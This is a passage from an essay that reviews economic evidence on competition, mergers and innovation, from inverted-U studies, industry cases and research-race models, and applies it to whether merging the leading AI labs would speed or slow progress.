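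### Attempts to repeat the finding

The downturn depends partly on the type of curve fitted to the data. *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, observes that the raw data points appear to level off without turning down. The 2005 paper used a quadratic curve, which cannot level off without eventually turning down.

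Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, then reanalysed the data with a curve made of two slopes joined by a bend, which allows a downturn but does not force one. He still found an inverted-U, with a probability above 99% that the slope is first positive and then negative. However, this result relied on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in all 17 industries, from leather and furniture to machinery and computers. In an earlier draft, Gelman also noted that the fitted curves explain very little of the variation in patents. He doubted that patents were a good measure of innovation, or profit margins a good measure of competition, and he thought it odd to relate patents to margins in the same year, since that leaves no time for research.

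Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, used the same British data and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a new federal court to hear patent appeals. The court matters because the study counted patents at the US patent office. Competition and innovation rose together from 1973 to 1982, but there was no relationship between them afterwards. If this is right, the inverted-U could come from combining two periods in which competition and innovation were related differently.

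Results from American data conflict. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship among listed manufacturing firms in the United States. To isolate the effect of competition, Hashmi used exchange rates, which change how much pressure an industry faces from abroad. But a 2011 draft of the paper used other measures of foreign competition and found a positive relationship.

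The draft used data on 7,789 firms, about 25 times as many as the British study. To reconcile its positive result with the British curve, Hashmi assumed that American firms were closer together technologically than British ones. In the published version, Hashmi had to assume the reverse, that British firms were closer together. Because this explanation fits opposite results equally well, it gives little reason to believe either. In the draft's data, the average technological gap was the same in both countries.

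In the draft, the average competition score was 0.76 for American industries and 0.95 for British ones. If the two scores are comparable, American industries are far below the level of competition at which British innovation peaked, and more competition should increase innovation in nearly all of them. That is hard to reconcile with the published negative result.

Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, found an inverted-U between competition and innovation in American data, using several measures of innovation. They described it as a correlation and did not claim that competition caused the differences in innovation.

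Griffith and Van Reenen review this literature and conclude that the inverted-U "has held up reasonably well", though on average the relationship is more often positive than negative. They list supporting studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and studies from Sweden and Japan that cast doubt on it. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the review is not independent, but it reports the contrary evidence openly.

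One exception they discuss is a Spanish study by Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis, who found a positive relationship between competition and innovation and added the threat of closure to the model. A follower that might go out of business has a reason to innovate even if catching up would bring little profit. For a trailing AI company that lives on investors' money, this version may be more realistic than the original, in which a follower can earn nothing indefinitely without closing.

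I would overstate the evidence if I treated the British peak as universal. The rising part of the curve has more support than the falling part, and the position of the peak is uncertain even for the industries in the sample.

### The laboratory version

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants could pay for research that moved their technology up one step. The experimenters set the degree of competition themselves, which avoided the problem of measuring it. They made competition tougher by lowering what participants earned when their technology was level with a rival's.

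Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues report that tougher competition led participants who were tied with their rival to invest significantly more in research. Participants who were behind invested less, especially when the time horizon was short. Tougher competition also left fewer pairs tied. All three results agree with the model.

A firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can get ahead, and it may run out of time. If AI labs expect the contest to end within a few years, a lab that falls behind might therefore give up more readily than a firm in an ordinary industry.

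An experiment like this tests whether people respond to the model's incentives under the model's rules, but not whether those rules describe a real industry, which is the more doubtful assumption for AI.

### More than two firms

The 2005 model can't directly represent a merger, because it always has two firms and changes only how hard they compete. *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly* (Gilbert, Riis and Riis, 2017) extends the model to any number of firms. At each moment, some firms are in the lead and the rest are one step behind. When one of the joint leaders innovates, every other firm becomes a follower. In a slight change from the 2005 model, copying makes research cheaper for firms that are behind.

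They first assumed that firms sell somewhat different products. With two firms, making the products much closer substitutes multiplied the innovation rate by about four. Changing the number of firms mattered less. Going from three firms to two reduced innovation by about 16% when products were moderately good substitutes and by about 20% when they were very close ones. Innovation peaked at three firms in the first case and at five in the second, so it followed an inverted-U in the number of firms, though not in the strength of competition.

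Then they supposed that all firms sell the same product, as in the 2005 model. Even without copying, reducing collusion between two firms lowered innovation by about 10%. Yet adding more firms raised it, and losing one could do significant harm even in an industry with five or six. The effect of stronger competition between two firms therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of adding or removing a firm, and the two effects can be opposite.

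In an industry of few firms with different products, losing one firm lowered innovation more when copying cut a follower's research costs by 90% than when there was no copying. This agrees with the 2005 model about the role of copying, although both rely on the assumption that a sole leader does no research.

Under that assumption, a single firm would be a permanent sole leader and would never innovate, so the extended model cannot be used to compare two firms with one. Gilbert and colleagues also left out what a merger might save by ending duplicated research or combining complementary programmes, though they said such savings could matter in a real case. Marshall and Parra (2016) studied firms that compete in both research and sales and found that losing a competitor can increase research, depending on how profits vary with the number of firms.

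Cavenaile and colleagues built a model with several large firms and many small ones in each industry, and fitted it to American data from 1976 to 2004. They estimated that small firms became weaker competitors after 1994, which raised the large firms' profits and encouraged them to innovate. When they restored the small firms' earlier strength in the model, economic growth fell by about a fifth.

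In AI, the developers most like those small firms are the ones who release free models a little behind the frontier. If the comparison holds, free models may slow the leading labs by limiting what they can charge. A merger of the leading labs would not remove that limit on prices.

### Where frontier labs would be on the curve

Full collusion in the 2005 model differs from a merger because two colluding firms still have a reason to race, since whichever gets ahead takes the other's profit. A single owner of both would collect the same total profit, p, whether they were level or one step apart, so it would do no research. This follows from the model's simplifying assumption that only the gap between firms affects their profit. A merged commercial lab could sell more or charge more if its models were better, so it would have at least that reason to improve them.

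The model fits shared ownership better than it fits a merger. If the public fund in Senator Sanders's bill softened competition between the labs, D would fall. A fall from 1 to 0.5 (full collusion) would reduce innovation by 20% in the fast-copying example and raise it by 8% in the slow-copying one. A fund with half the shares would probably lead to less than full collusion, so the change would be smaller in either case.

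The British data are even less useful for answering the merger question. The economists removed firms involved in large mergers from the sample. They also measured patents per firm, which can rise after a merger even if the industry's total falls. If two firms with ten patents each became one firm with 15, the average would rise by half while the total fell by a quarter. Patent counts also don't show how soon anyone reached a particular technology. An AI lab could be the first to reach a given capability while keeping its best ideas secret and unpatented.

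Profit margins cannot be used to place the labs on the British curve, because the result depends on whether research counts as a cost. According to figures from Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's margin in 2025 was about −85% if research is counted. Its competition score would then be 1.85, making it much more competitive than any industry in the British study. If research is not counted, its margin was about 31% and its score would be 0.69, making it much less competitive than any of those industries.

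How close the labs are is a better guide. In the two-firm model, tougher competition speeds up innovation if the firms are level more than a third of the time. Frontier labs easily meet that condition if "level" means that customers see little difference between their best AI systems, as Schneier and Sanders believe they do. The labs might not meet it if every small benchmark lead counted. The looser definition fits the two-firm model better, because the leader in that model takes the entire market, and no AI lab has come close to doing that.

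AI labs also overtake each other directly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably surpassed GPT-5 without Google having to match it first. A follower in the 2005 model has to draw level before it can lead, so it gains less from catching up. Being able to go straight into the lead should make competition less discouraging for labs that are behind.

The copying rate is harder to estimate. Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind, but they also do their own research, so the copying rate can't be worked out from the length of the delay alone. Suppose a follower takes four months on average to catch up. If copying alone would take eight months, it accounts for half of the catching up, and the industry is near the middle rows of the table, where competition makes little difference to innovation. If copying alone would take five months, it accounts for four fifths, and competition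 clearly speeds up innovation. If it would take 20 months, competition slightly slows innovation.

The frontier labs are probably on the rising part of the curve or near its top. They are close together, they seem to copy one another fairly quickly, and a lab that falls behind can jump ahead. Griffith and Van Reenen report a similar argument about mergers from Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist at the European Commission's competition department, that the most contested mergers tend to be in markets that already have too little competition, where losing more of it slows innovation. A merger of all the leading American labs would go well beyond the cases he had in mind.

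Debt may partly substitute for rivals. A working-paper version of the 2005 study predicted that firms under pressure from debt may innovate more, particularly where competition is weak. A merged commercial lab with large loans might therefore keep working hard to repay them, while a taxpayer-funded project would not face that pressure.

Even on the rising part of the curve, the effects of competition are mostly small compared with what pooling could add. In the worked example, ending collusion raises innovation by at most 24%, and in the extended model, losing a third firm lowers it by 16% to 20%. Under Greenblatt's formula, four equal labs get a fourfold gain from merging. Someone who expects a single project to be slower needs a stronger reason than the inverted-U, such as a collapse of effort once the last rival is gone, or a lot of waste in the merged organisation.

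## What happened when real industries lost or gained rivals

The evidence for the inverted-U comes from many industries, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a leading firm loses its last serious rival. Other economists have studied single industries in which the main firms merged or a government broke up a dominant company. A few have also estimated how fast an industry would have advanced with only one firm.

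### Intel without AMD

From 1993 to 2004, Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Goettler and Gordon estimated how fast processors would have improved if AMD had never existed. They measured innovation by how well processors did on speed tests, so their results show how soon a capability arrives, which few studies of competition can do.

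No data exist on the processor industry without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of the industry. They estimated how much customers would pay for a faster processor and how efficiently each firm turned research spending into better processors, then used the model to calculate what would happen with different firms in the market.

| Who makes processors | Research spending per quarter | Improvements per quarter | Average price |
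|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.60 | $194 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.62 | $297 |
| Intel and an equally strong copy of itself | $652 million | 0.50 | $147 |
| A planner who counts customers' gains as well as profits | $6,672 million | 0.87 | $44 |

Each improvement makes the best processor about 20% faster. Intel alone would have made improvements 4.2% more often than Intel and AMD did together, so it would have matched their twelve years of progress in about eleven and a half years.

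The main reason is that processors do not wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with the processors it had sold, because people with working computers buy new ones only when the new ones are much better. With no rival to undercut it, Intel could also have charged more for each improvement. If first-time buyers had been arriving faster, Intel's sales would have depended less on upgrades, and Intel alone would have innovated more slowly than the two firms in competition.

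AI labs do not sell durable goods. A customer who stops paying for Claude cannot keep using it, and a lab can withdraw an old model whenever it likes. A merged commercial lab would therefore have much less need to outdo its own past models than Intel had. Its market would also contain many first-time buyers, if AI keeps growing as it has. But anyone can download and keep open-weight models, so these would keep competing with a merged lab as old Intel chips competed with new ones.

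In the model, the result also depends on how easily firms can copy each other and on what customers value. Two firms innovate faster than one when copying is moderately easy, but one firm is faster when copying is very easy or impossible. Without copying, a firm that falls seven steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows down. Two firms are also faster when customers care a great deal about quality and little about price. Companies that want the best coding model may have these preferences, though Goettler and Gordon found that processor buyers were far from having them.

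The comparison with two equal firms favours a merger more strongly. Intel alone would have innovated about 25% faster than Intel and an identical rival, because two equal firms cut prices so far that research earns them little. Frontier labs are close to equal in strength, so this case may fit them better than the actual contest between Intel and AMD.

These results cannot show how much a merged lab would gain from pooling, because the model puts a ceiling on progress. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such models, gives the formula for the chance that a firm makes an improvement in a given quarter:

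chance = ax / (1 + ax).

Here x is research spending and a is the firm's efficiency, about 0.001 for Intel when x is in millions of dollars. Spending $1,672 million gives about a 63% chance of an improvement each quarter, and that chance can't exceed 100% however much the firm spends. The industry was already making 0.6 improvements a quarter, so it could have become at most about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit, so the small effect of removing AMD is weak evidence against a large gain from pooling compute.

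The planner in the last row is the closest example in these studies of an ideal national project. It would sell processors at cost, spend eight times as much on research as Intel and AMD, and innovate 45% faster. The whole gain comes from spending more, which a government could also achieve by subsidising rival firms. The planner runs research as efficiently as Intel did, which a new government project might not.

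Goettler and Gordon modelled a market in which AMD had never existed, rather than one in which Intel and AMD merged. Intel therefore doesn't gain AMD's engineers or designs in their model, and it doesn't have to combine two organisations.

### Hard disk drives

Hard disk drive makers went through a change of technology and a long series of mergers. Mitsuru Igami (2017) studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which newcomers made faster than established firms. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, he estimated that the move cost established firms less than it cost newcomers, so expense does not explain the delay.

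Igami then used his model to simulate splitting each established firm in two, with one half selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. The gap between established firms and newcomers shrank by 57%. This is a direct estimate of the replacement effect, which was large. Adopting the new size early would also discourage newcomers, and without that motive, 38% fewer established firms would have adopted it in the long run. A merged commercial lab that faced no newcomers would still have a reason to delay, but would no longer need to move early to discourage them.

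About a dozen drive makers merged or closed over the next 20 years until only three were left. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) modelled those years and found that the incentive to innovate rises with the number of firms and then reaches a plateau, rather than falling as in the inverted-U. In an article for the LSE business blog, they put the start of the plateau at four or five firms. They explain that a strong firm does not care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, while a weak one sees no point in investing because it expects to close anyway.

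In slides from 2019, Igami and Uetake simulated the industry under different merger rules. Each rule blocks further mergers once the number of firms falls to a set level.

| Mergers stop when this many firms remain | Total innovations | Average level of the best technology (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| 6 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

Allowing firms to merge until only one was left led to 7% fewer innovations than blocking mergers once three remained, but the best available technology was almost the same in both cases. Most of the lost innovations probably would have come from firms that were catching up.

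The simulation understates the effect of a monopoly, because firms that are allowed to merge don't form one immediately. Even under the most permissive rule, the simulated industry had an average of 5.8 firms over the period, compared with 6.2 under the three-firm rule.

Igami and Uetake also changed their recommended cut-off. In a 2016 draft they recommended stopping mergers at five firms, but in the published paper they conclude that stopping at three is about right. Both cut-offs take account of prices as well as innovation, and either would forbid a merger that left only one or two firms.

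The prospect of a merger also affects research before the merger happens, because investors have more reason to fund firms that expect to be able to merge or sell themselves at a good price. In the hard-drive model, this benefit was much smaller than the harm from the later loss of competition. For AI, the effect would depend on the terms investors expected. They might put in more money now if they thought the government would pay generously for the labs, but would put in less if they feared a cheap seizure.

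In 2011 and 2012, mergers reduced the number of hard disk drive makers from five to three. Seagate bought Samsung's drive business, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's, part of which went to Toshiba. In *Mergers and Innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019) tracked the three remaining firms' research spending, patents, number of new products and price per gigabyte from 2007 to 2016.

All four measures improved at Seagate after the mergers. Western Digital's research intensity rose, but it launched fewer new products. Toshiba launched more products but patented less. The price of a gigabyte fell for all three, though it probably would have fallen without the mergers too.

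It is hard to tell how much the mergers contributed to any of this. Western Digital's research intensity started rising at the end of 2009, well before its merger, and Toshiba's had jumped in 2009 too. Solid-state drives, which are faster and have no moving parts, were also taking some of the hard drive's customers, and that may have kept pressure on the three remaining firms to innovate. Chinese labs and open-weight models might put similar pressure on a merged American lab. The study at least shows that an industry can lose two of its five firms without an obvious collapse in innovation.

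The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a 2016 model of the car industry by Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck. In the model, adding a carmaker lowers the industry's rate of innovation, and adding a high-quality one lowers it more. To make the problem small enough to solve, they allowed at most five firms and treated each brand as a single product. The survey says these simplifications affect the result in ways that are difficult to assess, and warns more generally against applying such models to new industries.

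### Mergers between drug companies

Like AI labs, drug companies spend heavily on research that often fails. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied mergers among pharmaceutical firms in Europe by matching the companies involved with similar ones that did not merge. After a merger, patenting and research spending fell substantially at the merged company. They also fell at its rivals, by more than 20% within four years, according to Haucap and Stiebale, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*.

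A merged company might spend less because it has closed duplicate projects, which need not delay any new drug. This cannot explain why its rivals also cut back, since they had nothing to combine. Haucap and colleagues say the result fits a model of a patent race in which firms were already doing a lot of research before the merger. If one competitor drops out, the others have less reason to hurry. Frontier labs also do a lot of research, so any lab left outside a partial merger could slow down for the same reason.

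The study's main weakness is that companies choose when to merge. A drug company that is running out of promising drugs has a good reason to buy another, and its rivals may be running out of ideas in the same area of medicine. The company and its rivals would then do less research even without the merger. Matching companies on their past records reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because outsiders do not see what managers know about their own laboratories. The study also does not show whether any drug later reached patients.

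Other evidence on mergers is less consistent. Bennato and colleagues list several more studies of drug companies that found less innovation after mergers, but they also cite work in which research or patenting went up. In one study they mention, the buyer's research spending fell as a share of its sales because sales rose sharply, not because it cut research.

### IG Farben and the Bell System

Break-ups avoid some of these difficulties because a government, not the company, decides on them. IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world before the Second World War and accounted for up to 16.5% of German chemical patents. The Allies split it up in 1952 because of its importance to the German war effort and its crimes, which included a major part in the Auschwitz concentration camp. They divided it largely along the borders of their occupation zones, and the three biggest new companies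 were BASF, Bayer and Hoechst.

*Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (Poege, 2022) compares chemical technologies where the Allies' breakup of the company created a lot of new competition with those where it changed little. Patenting in the two groups moved in parallel before 1952, then rose strongly in the technologies with more new competition, and the gap lasted. The Allies were not trying to promote innovation, so the breakup is closer to an experiment than an ordinary merger is.

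Most of the extra patents came from German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben. The successor companies patented more too, and each specialised more than before, so the split did not simply make them duplicate each other's work. All three did research on plastics and synthetic fibres, but they often took different approaches and developed different products. Poege thinks the successors innovated more and other firms then learned from them. If so, the benefit depended on knowledge spreading between companies, and would be smaller among AI labs that kept their secrets well.

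IG Farben spread its research across at least 25 laboratories in Germany, and many of its units had their own patent offices. That makes it a fairly close match for a merged AI lab with rival teams inside it. Patenting still increased after the laboratories got separate owners, which suggests that internal competition had not fully replaced competition between separate companies.

More patents do not necessarily mean more inventions, since a company with new competitors has more reason to patent what it would otherwise have kept secret. To check this, Poege used the text of each patent to estimate its influence on later ones. By this measure, average quality fell just after the break-up but recovered within a few years. The post-war recovery also complicates the findings, although Poege allowed for war damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of Germany.

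The American telephone monopoly was in some ways more like a national project. Before 1984 the Bell System, run by AT&T, provided more than 85% of local and long-distance telephone service and held 82% of the telephone equipment market. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. An antitrust case forced AT&T to give up its local telephone companies, and many people feared that Bell Laboratories would decline.

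Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies it didn't work on. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than they otherwise would have (margin of error 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, but outsiders more than made up the difference, and Bell produced as many of the most important patents as before. Outsiders also explored a wider range of technologies, and research spending in the industry rose.

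Bell's break-up is a poor guide to merging rival labs because it separated the local networks from the businesses that made equipment and carried long-distance calls, rather than dividing Bell's research among competitors. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's factories in 1982 and 58% in 1986. Inventors outside Bell could now reach customers, which gave them a reason to invent. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of about 15% in oil patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had controlled the transport of oil and used that control to keep competitors out.

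An AI project could gain the same kind of control through compute. If one organisation held most of the country's AI chips, outsiders with a promising idea would need its permission to test the idea at scale. A merger that left plenty of chips on the open market would hinder outsiders less.

### Rivalry at home and shared research

Sakakibara and Porter (2001), in *Competing at Home to Win Abroad*, found that the Japanese industries with the largest shares of world exports tended to have strong competition at home. Supporters of national projects sometimes cite Japan too, because its government encouraged companies to cooperate on research while the country was catching up with the United States. Sakakibara and Porter measured competition by how much companies' market shares changed from year to year, and its link with exports was stronger in industries that did a lot of research. But exports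 are an indirect measure of how fast technology advances, and rapid innovation by itself makes market shares unstable.

Cooperation could still help in the right conditions. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) examined government-sponsored consortia in which Japanese companies did research together but remained separate businesses. Members patented more in the consortium's field when they had more to learn from each other and when the work was basic research. The paper found weaker evidence that consortia did worse when their members competed directly for customers. Frontier AI labs have a lot to learn from one another but also compete for the same customers, so the first finding suggests cooperation would help them, while the second suggests it would work less well.

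The best-known American consortium is SEMATECH, which 14 semiconductor companies formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods, with about $100 million a year from the federal government. Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year.

The companies may have cut research spending because they no longer had to pay for the same experiments, in which case they got as much research done for less money. Or each company may have relaxed once it knew that its competitors would have the same methods. Irwin and Klenow leaned towards the first explanation, but spending would fall in either case. Deciding between them would take evidence on whether manufacturing methods improved as quickly as they would have without SEMATECH.

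Even on the favourable reading, SEMATECH sped up research only if the companies spent the savings on more of it, and their total research budgets fell. A merged AI lab would also have to spend its savings on more research to speed it up.

How a government pays firms can matter, as well as how many firms there are. Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* compares the German and American synthetic rubber programmes around the Second World War. IG Farben sold rubber to the German state at fixed prices, so it kept whatever it saved by producing more cheaply. The American firms had cost-plus contracts, which covered their costs and added a fee. IG Farben improved its efficiency more, despite its dominant position at home. But this is evidence about production costs, and a fixed price is harder to set for an AI capability that nobody has built yet.

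### From four or five labs to one

High-tech industries have rarely merged down to a single firm, because regulators do not allow it. Igami and Uetake's slides cite the Federal Trade Commission's record on high-tech mergers from 1996 to 2011, when American authorities blocked none of the mergers that would have taken an industry from five firms to four, a third of those from four to three, and all of those that would have left two firms or one. Estimates for a single firm therefore come from models, or are inferred from what changed when a dominant firm was broken up.

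| Industry and change | Does it measure how fast the best technology advanced? | Does it include a lone firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Processors without AMD | Yes | Yes, simulated |
| Hard drives under different merger rules | Yes | In some simulations |
| Hard drives, from five firms to three | Partly, through products and prices | No |
| European drug mergers | No, patents and research spending | No |
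| IG Farben's break-up | No, patents | No, it was dominant but had competitors |
| The Bell System's break-up | No, patents and research spending | Nearly, but Bell's research was not divided |

The studies with the most worrying findings about mergers rely on patents or research spending. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that research spending is an input, and that a patent can cover anything from a new technology worth billions to a trivial improvement. Bennato and colleagues found that research spending predicted new hard drives and lower prices better than patents did. The two simulations that measure the technology itself found small effects on the frontier, a 4% gain with Intel alone in the market and a loss of about 1% in the average level of hard-drive technology. Neither figure is strong evidence, because each depends heavily on the model used.

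Total research and research per firm can also move in different directions. Bennato and colleagues cite a study of mobile phone operators by Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, which found that each operator in a concentrated market invested more, but total industry investment was no higher. Greenblatt's formula predicts roughly the same for AI labs that merge.

Going from five AI labs to three would probably change the pace of the frontier little. The hard-drive plateau and the actual mergers of 2011 and 2012 both support this, though the drug mergers are a reason for doubt. Going from two labs to one is riskier, because the remaining lab would have no close competitor and customers would have no alternative. Even then, nothing in these industries suggests that innovation would stop. Intel would have kept innovating without AMD, and Bell Laboratories invented the transistor while it was part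 of a monopoly.

After both break-ups, most of the extra patents came from companies outside the old giant, which suggests that outsiders could matter to AI progress too. A count of frontier labs leaves out such companies, some of which might not exist yet. Most of them would stay in business if the five leading labs merged but outsiders could still buy chips, hire researchers and sell to the public, though not if a national project absorbed the country's compute and staff.

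## Races, parallel attempts and duplicated work

A merger changes both how many teams attempt an advance and how hard each team tries. Economists' models of research races, such as Reinganum's, can separate these two effects, which studies of whole industries mostly cannot do.

### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a lab has an arrival rate of 0.2 a year. It has the same small chance of success each day, however long it has already been trying, and on average it waits 1/0.2 = 5 years. When several labs work independently, their rates add up. With three such labs, the first success comes after an average of

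1/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1.67 years.

None of the three has become faster. The wait is shorter because only the luckiest of them has to succeed.

Now suppose the three labs merge. The new lab has three times the compute, but with square-root returns this multiplies the arrival rate by only √3, or about 1.73. If it puts everything into one programme, its rate is 0.35 and it waits 2.9 years, compared with 1.67 years for the three rivals. If it instead sets up three independent teams, each as well equipped as one of the old labs, it also waits 1.67 years. The rivals' advantage comes from making separate attempts, which a single owner can also do.

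If the rivals all follow the same approach and succeed or fail together, three labs take five years, just as one would, and the merged lab's single programme is faster. Real labs would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. If part of each lab's arrival rate comes from breakthroughs that all three would make at the same moment, the rivals still beat the single programme unless this shared part is more than 63% of the total.

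Some overlap between rival labs' research is likely. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that the possible ways of attacking a problem are often public knowledge, even in applied work where companies keep much of what they learn secret. The overlap would probably grow if the labs all used similar AI systems to do their research.

Square-root returns are a pessimistic assumption about the merged lab. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling both compute and research labour triples speed. If arrival rates followed that formula, the merged lab would do as well as three independent rivals.

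The example also treats the new capability as one breakthrough, although reaching it might take a long series of advances. The table compares a single breakthrough that would take a lone lab five years with ten successive advances that would take it six months each.

| Who does the research | Average wait for one breakthrough | Average wait for ten advances |
|---|---|---|
| One of the original labs, alone | 5 years | 5 years |
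| Three independent rivals that keep their advances secret | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Three independent rivals that copy each advance at once | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| A merged lab with one programme | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| A merged lab with three teams that share each advance | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Over ten advances, each lab's good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the fastest of three secretive labs isn't much faster than the average one. The merged lab's single programme is faster than the three labs when the capability needs four or more advances. As in the earlier example of four labs, rivals stay ahead only if they copy each other quickly.

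In the last row, teams share every advance and still try different things, which may be too hopeful. The Innovation Growth Lab describes a computational biology contest, run by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, in which some contestants could see each other's work before the end. They tried fewer approaches than contestants who could not, but their results improved more steadily and eventually clustered around the best performance. Losing some variety therefore did not stop them from finding a very good answer.

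### How hard rivals try

A lab's arrival rate depends on how much it decides to spend. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumes that each firm pays for its research once, at the start, and that the first to succeed wins the whole prize. Under these assumptions, each additional rival makes a firm less likely to win, so the firm spends less. Total spending still rises, and the first success comes sooner.

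Lee and Wilde's reply, *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), changes one assumption by having firms pay running costs until one of them succeeds. An extra rival shortens the time a firm expects to keep paying, which makes a high rate of spending more affordable, so each firm spends more. Under either assumption, the first success comes sooner with more firms.

The figures below come from solving both models with the made-up numbers from Reinganum's example: a prize of 100, an interest rate of 10%, and a cost of 50x² for an arrival rate of x, paid once in one model and every year in the other. The last row shows a single owner who runs three teams to maximize their combined profit.

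| Who does the research | Rate per team if firms pay once | Average wait | Rate per team if firms pay every year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.40 | 30 months | 0.36 | 33 months |
| Two rivals | 0.50 | 12 months | 0.70 | 9 months |
| Three rivals | 0.46 | 9 months | 0.81 | 5 months |
| Four rivals | 0.42 | 7 months | 0.86 | 3 months |
| One owner, three teams | 0.20 | 20 months | 0.23 | 18 months |

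Loury's finding that each firm spends less as more rivals enter applies only when there are already at least two firms. Even in his model, a firm that gets its first rival can spend more, as it does here, because it can no longer take its time. In both versions, going from two firms to one delays the first success far more than going from four to three.

The last row also qualifies the claim that separate owners don't matter. The single owner makes as many attempts as three rivals do, but its teams work much more slowly, because a success by one team adds little for the owner if another is about to succeed. A rival firm ignores that overlap because it gains by beating the others.

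The rivals' speed is partly wasteful. Loury concluded that each firm does more research than is best for society, assuming that the invention is worth no more to society than to the winner. That conclusion also holds under Lee and Wilde's changed assumption. In the example with yearly costs, three rivals expect to make 57 between them, while the single owner expects to make 77. A government that thought early arrival was worth much more than the labs' profits might still prefer the rivals, or might pay a single owner's teams to go faster.

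Some of what AI labs spend on research, such as the money for a data centre or a long contract for chips, is close to Loury's single payment. Salaries and rented chips are running costs.

In both models, as in Reinganum's, the loser gets nothing, which is too harsh an assumption for AI labs and scientists. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams of biologists who lost a race to publish were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. When the reward for second place is fairly large, the gap between rivals and a single owner shrinks.

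In some markets, the number of firms doesn't affect how much research gets done. In *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, Sah and Stiglitz (1987) modeled firms that choose how many projects to run, and assumed that if two firms succeeded, competition would eliminate their profits. An extra project then pays only if all the others fail, whoever owns them, so the total number of projects doesn't depend on the number of firms. That assumption fits AI poorly at present, since OpenAI and Anthropic have similar products and both bring in tens of billions of dollars a year.

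### Parallel attempts under one owner

The classic argument for trying several approaches at once is about a customer with a single budget, the United States Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) advised the Air Force to run parallel projects when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

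In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it finds one and a poor one if it doesn't.

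| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Nelson concluded that people should be wary of "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". Scherer objects that Nelson never considered building prototypes one after another, which is the cheapest option in the table but also the slowest. Building them in parallel costs the Air Force more than that but takes less time.

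AI research has some features that favour parallel attempts. Nobody knows beforehand which changes to a model will work, and trying an idea on a small model costs far less than training a frontier model. Nelson's advice would then be to test many ideas at once and use only the best in a full-scale system. A merged lab could do this with a single big training run, while rival labs would each pay for their own. The argument for parallel work is weaker for big runs, unless small experiments can't show which approach will work at full scale.

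The atomic bomb project is Scherer's most famous case. American officials first supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and continued four of them into production. In May 1942 they expected each of the five to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of their two favourites, but it proved unworkable at the time, and they cancelled its production plant eleven months later. If they had backed only their favourites, they might have lost a year or more on a method that failed. They also developed and used two bomb designs.

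A single owner can improve on independent rivals by assigning its teams different approaches. Suppose only one of five approaches works. If three labs each pick one at random, the chance that at least one lab picks the right one is 49%. If one owner assigns three teams to three different approaches, the chance is 60%. In a similar simulation, Scherer threw 100 random darts at a board of 100 possible projects, and about 36 landed on a project that an earlier dart had already hit.

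Scherer also warns that one organisation may favour certain broad approaches, making its parallel teams more alike than separate firms would be. In the five-approach example, an owner who gave all three teams the same favoured approach would have only a 20% chance of picking the right one.

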